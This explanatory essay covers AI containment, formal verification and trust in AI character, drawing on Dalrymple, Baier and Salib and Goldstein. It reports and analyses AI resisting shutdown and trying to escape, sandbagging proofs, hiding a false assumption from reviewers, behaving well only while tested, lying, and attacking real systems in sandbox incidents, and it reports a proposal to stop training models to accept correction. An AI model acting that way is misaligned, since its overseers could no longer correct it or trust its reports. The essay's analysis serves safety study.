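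Another reply is to look for narrow tasks with large benefits. Dalrymple suggests protecting people from engineered viruses with an automated factory that builds factories for protective masks. A verifier would only have to show that the robots make masks and nothing else, such as drones. This avoids having to model biology to decide which genetic sequences are dangerous. But even Dalrymple thinks that tasks with provably unique answers produce at most 12 per cent of GDP. The argument from discretion therefore shows that verification can cover only a limited share of work, but it doesn't show that a guarantee is unsound where one exists.

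### One box among many systems

A perfect container protects people only from the system inside it. Suppose ten companies each run a system with a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent. If nine companies adopt perfect containers, it falls to 2 per cent.

That would be a large improvement, but it might not last. The tenth company can sell all the work that a contained system can't do. It may use the profits to build a more dangerous system, and the other nine would then have a reason to loosen their containment.

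Dalrymple's plans from 2022 to 2025 relied on an international agreement to prevent this by making everyone with enough computing power use AI safely. He no longer thinks such an agreement is feasible. One reason is a Reuters report from late 2025 about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Dalrymple argues that even a credible chance of the project succeeding makes a slowdown unattractive to China's leaders.

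Dalrymple's other reason is that governments now worry less about their own AI turning on them than about a rival's AI. For example, a government would rather race if it saw a 1 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 10 per cent chance that a rival would secretly break the agreement and defeat it. He thinks a serious accident could still change this, but considers that unlikely.

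He gave the interview before August and September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work without a treaty. Those pauses show that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. But they lasted only weeks, and OpenAI called its own a competitive sacrifice, so they are weak evidence that a lasting agreement is possible.

Verification can also help people whose rivals refuse to use it. A phone with a fully verified operating system would resist some attacks by uncontained AI, regardless of which agreements the attacker's country had signed. Dalrymple considers this kind of defence unusually well suited to cyberattacks. Defending against biological attacks is harder, but masks and buildings that keep out contaminated air also work without the attacker's cooperation.

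He also still thinks the United States and China could agree to limit misuse by offering their most capable models only with safeguards instead of publishing the weights. Both countries could keep racing under such an agreement, which makes it easier to accept, but it would not reduce the risk from their own military systems.

### How Dalrymple came to rely on AI's goodness

Dalrymple still believes engineers could build containers and safety cases for narrow uses. But he now expects some dangerous AI to be uncontained, so he places more hope in other AI systems being good enough to defend against it.

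Dalrymple was eight when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and began to expect that intelligent machines would be wise. He changed his mind many years later because of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying any human games and beat an earlier program that had studied huge numbers of them. He concluded that an AI could become extremely capable without learning anything from people, and he began to work on containment. He also studied moral philosophy at Oxford, but could not work out how to train a system to be wise, so he returned to formal methods.

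Meanwhile, he questioned new language models to see whether they were becoming wise. He thought the models from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3 were not. Then, in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be heading in the right direction. He regards Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as steps backwards and Fable 5 as a recovery. His estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe fell from more than 70 per cent in 2022 to less than 5 per cent.

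That figure does not mean he is 95 per cent confident of a good future. He puts the chance of a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power at 20 to 30 per cent. He also considers it inevitable that biological humans will gradually lose their power to AI, though he doesn't think this is necessarily bad.

Part of Dalrymple's optimism comes from research on how training in one area affects behaviour in others. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to praise Hitler. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training a model in one virtue should strengthen the others. Rewarding a model merely for passing tests can push it toward evil, which he thinks is why o3 became a "pathological liar". He expects companies to correct such mistakes because people don't want to buy a dishonest product.

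The rest comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Dalrymple believes that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover these truths and see that cooperation is the best strategy. By contrast, he understands Yudkowsky to hold that an intelligent system could have any of millions of consistent sets of values.

Even if moral truths exist, a system could know them and not care about them. Cooperation is also most beneficial between parties that need each other. Humans cooperate on a vast scale, yet they also run factory farms, which Dalrymple himself calls atrocious. The animals have little to offer in exchange for better treatment and no way to demand it, and people might one day be in the same position with AI.

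Dalrymple does not expect every AI system to be reliable, so he wants many of them to make decisions together. Suppose 20 systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against their users on a given day. If those chances are independent, the probability that a majority turn on the same day is about 2 in 10^28. But if all 20 share a flaw that makes them turn together, the probability is 1 in 1,000 a day, or about 31 per cent over a year.

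He would therefore include models from different companies, with different instructions. This would help against flaws that one company introduced, but less against flaws from training methods or data that all the companies use. He also concedes that he has no firm plan for how such a coalition would start.

Dalrymple's evidence consists largely of his own conversations with models, and he says on The Cognitive Revolution that he can't transfer it to anyone else. He tells listeners that they would be wrong to change their minds because of his conviction. Unlike a proof, his experience is therefore a poor basis for a company's safety decision or a government's policy.

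### Help from systems that nobody trusts

Containment and verification may themselves need help from trustworthy AI. In her 2026 plan for ARIA, Ammann assumes that AI agents can speed up verification "without needing to be blindly trusted", though she concedes that the gain depends on how aligned the agents are.

A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't make an AI system find a valid one. Suppose a company asks a system to prove that its network defences work. The system could deliberately leave a weakness open by reporting that it had found no proof for one component. The company couldn't easily distinguish this from a real failure to find a proof.

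The problem is worse when people need help to review specifications. ARIA wants AI tools that reveal hidden assumptions and direct reviewers' attention where it is most needed. Suppose a specification depends on 200 assumptions, one of which is false, and reviewers have time to check 20. If they choose at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of checking the false one. A helpful AI system could greatly improve those odds, but a deceptive one could reduce them to zero by leaving that assumption off the list it gives reviewers.

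Reviewers can limit this damage by choosing ten of the 20 assumptions at random themselves, which gives them a 50 per cent chance of checking the one that is wrong. They can also have several AI systems search for counterexamples. If one system describes the plastic sheet, the engineers can see that nobody could breathe through it, so they don't have to trust the system. But if none of the systems reports a problem, the engineers can't tell whether the specification is sound or the systems have withheld a problem they found.

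An untrusted AI system can therefore be very useful for producing things that people can check. But people need either a system they can trust or enough expertise of their own to notice what they have forgotten to ask for.

### Property, trade and resistance

Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, but people can rely on someone's habits, fears or self-interest without trusting them. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. A company that gives a model more freedom because it has always behaved well may likewise be relying only on its habits.

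Baier also describes a husband who concludes that only fear of punishment keeps his wife at her duties. Baier argues that he would then sensibly leave his wife almost no discretion, because she could use any she had to change the balance of power. In Baier's view, a relationship that depends on threats is morally rotten. Containment also reduces an AI's discretion, and some researchers worry about how a capable AI would respond.

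Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that treating advanced AI systems only as property gives them a reason to resist. Suppose a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a possible replacement shares 80 per cent. The owner has good reason to reprogram the first system or switch it off. A system that plans ahead would expect this and try to prevent it, because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to hate people.

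They use game theory to describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does. The following numbers, with the human payoff first, illustrate the idea:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and the AI faces the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1, although both would get 3 if neither attacked.

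Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. People could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more powerful, and the right would benefit the AI only by making people worse off.

Instead, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI system might provide a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. If future trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, then peace is worth 6 and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth only 4. Each side then does best by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same, but by attacking if it expects an attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible without guaranteeing it, and Salib and Goldstein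 say these rights are "not a panacea".

Containment could make such a bargain easier by lowering an AI system's chance of escape. Suppose a successful escape is worth 100 to the system and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. A 1 per cent chance of escape is then worth 1 on average, so the system should try it if its owner will replace it anyway. If it is offered peaceful trade worth 5, it does better by staying. If a weaker container gave it a 50 per cent chance of escape, trade would have to be worth more than 50. The example assumes that people can estimate what the system values, which may be as hard as checking whether it is good.

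The argument also applies only to systems with long-term goals that conflict with people's. Bengio's predictor, if it worked as intended, would have no reason to resist being switched off. An AI system that can make contracts and spend money has more ways to affect the world than an oracle, so these rights could weaken the containment they are meant to support. Salib and Goldstein consider the risk that AI systems would use their wealth to gain power, but expect the incentive to cooperate to outweigh it.

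Some experts fear that AI rights would make an off switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) examines how the law balances competing rights and finds no substantive legal obstacle to an off switch. If a hearing were required, it would probably have to come after an emergency shutdown, because an agent can do serious damage in minutes.

### Can anyone check a system's character?

People who rely on an AI system's character instead of a container need evidence that its character is good. Baier says reasonable trust requires good grounds for expecting good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The danger is that harm has not yet been noticed or that ill will is disguised.

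An AI system that recognises tests can produce a long record of good behaviour whatever its goals, which weakens the most obvious evidence for trusting it. A record from real work is better evidence, but it has a similar weakness, because a system with bad goals might behave well for as long as it lacked the power to achieve them. The wife in Baier's example may likewise sensibly do what her husband expects until her position changes.

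Dalrymple's conversations with models are another kind of evidence. He suggests that people spend about $50 having their own, by choosing a model without its usual instructions, asking it what instructions it would like, and developing them together over a dozen or so messages. This might be an interesting way to get to know a model, but a wise model and a good imitator of wise people could give the same answers.

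A good impression of a model can be misleading, as an example from the interview shows. The host, Nathan Labenz, thinks most heavy users would call Claude the best-aligned model, yet it was ruthless in business simulations by the company Andon Labs, while OpenAI's GPT played fairly. Dalrymple blames a training technique in which Anthropic tells Claude that an exercise is only an evaluation and that trying to break it is good. He thinks Claude learned that rules don't count in simulations, though he can't prove this. If he is right, a model can impress people in conversation and still behave badly whenever it classifies a situation as unreal. Anthropic's sandbox incidents make that possibility more worrying, because the models attacked real systems after being told they were in an exercise.

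Dalrymple replies that a badly misaligned model will reveal itself in many areas at once, as o3 did. The insecure-code experiment gives this some support, since it shows that one kind of bad training can have widespread visible effects. It doesn't show that every dangerous goal has such effects.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Labenz describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers interrupted a model during a task, asked it how it should approach the task, and trained it on approved answers. Afterwards, concepts such as integrity appeared in the model's internal activity during ordinary tasks, and its behaviour improved. This evidence is promising because it doesn't depend only on what the model says. But a model can represent the concept of integrity without acting on it when the stakes are high.

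Baier proposes as a moral test for trust that a decent relationship should survive each side knowing what the other is relying on. The same test shows why containers are easier to check. A sound payment limit works just as well if the agent has read its code, whereas a hidden test of an AI system's honesty stops working once the system recognises it.

Containers can also have faults, as the breaches of 2026 showed, but these are usually easier to find and repair than faults in a model. Anthropic could identify the open connections behind its incidents, but it had only suspicions about why its models had misbehaved.

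Good character would still be valuable because it could guide a system through situations that nobody had written a rule for. Developers can try to train it while keeping the system contained. Dalrymple would go further and stop training models to accept human correction, because he thinks they are now better than the average person at judging what they should do. If he is wrong about a model's character, stopping that training would weaken one of the main ways to correct the mistake.

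A company could instead give an AI system more freedom in small steps, such as raising its daily spending limit from £500 to £5,000 after a year without problems. This limits the loss if the system turns out to be bad. But before each increase the system had less to gain by misbehaving, so a year of good behaviour at £500 is weak evidence of what it would do with control of the whole bank.
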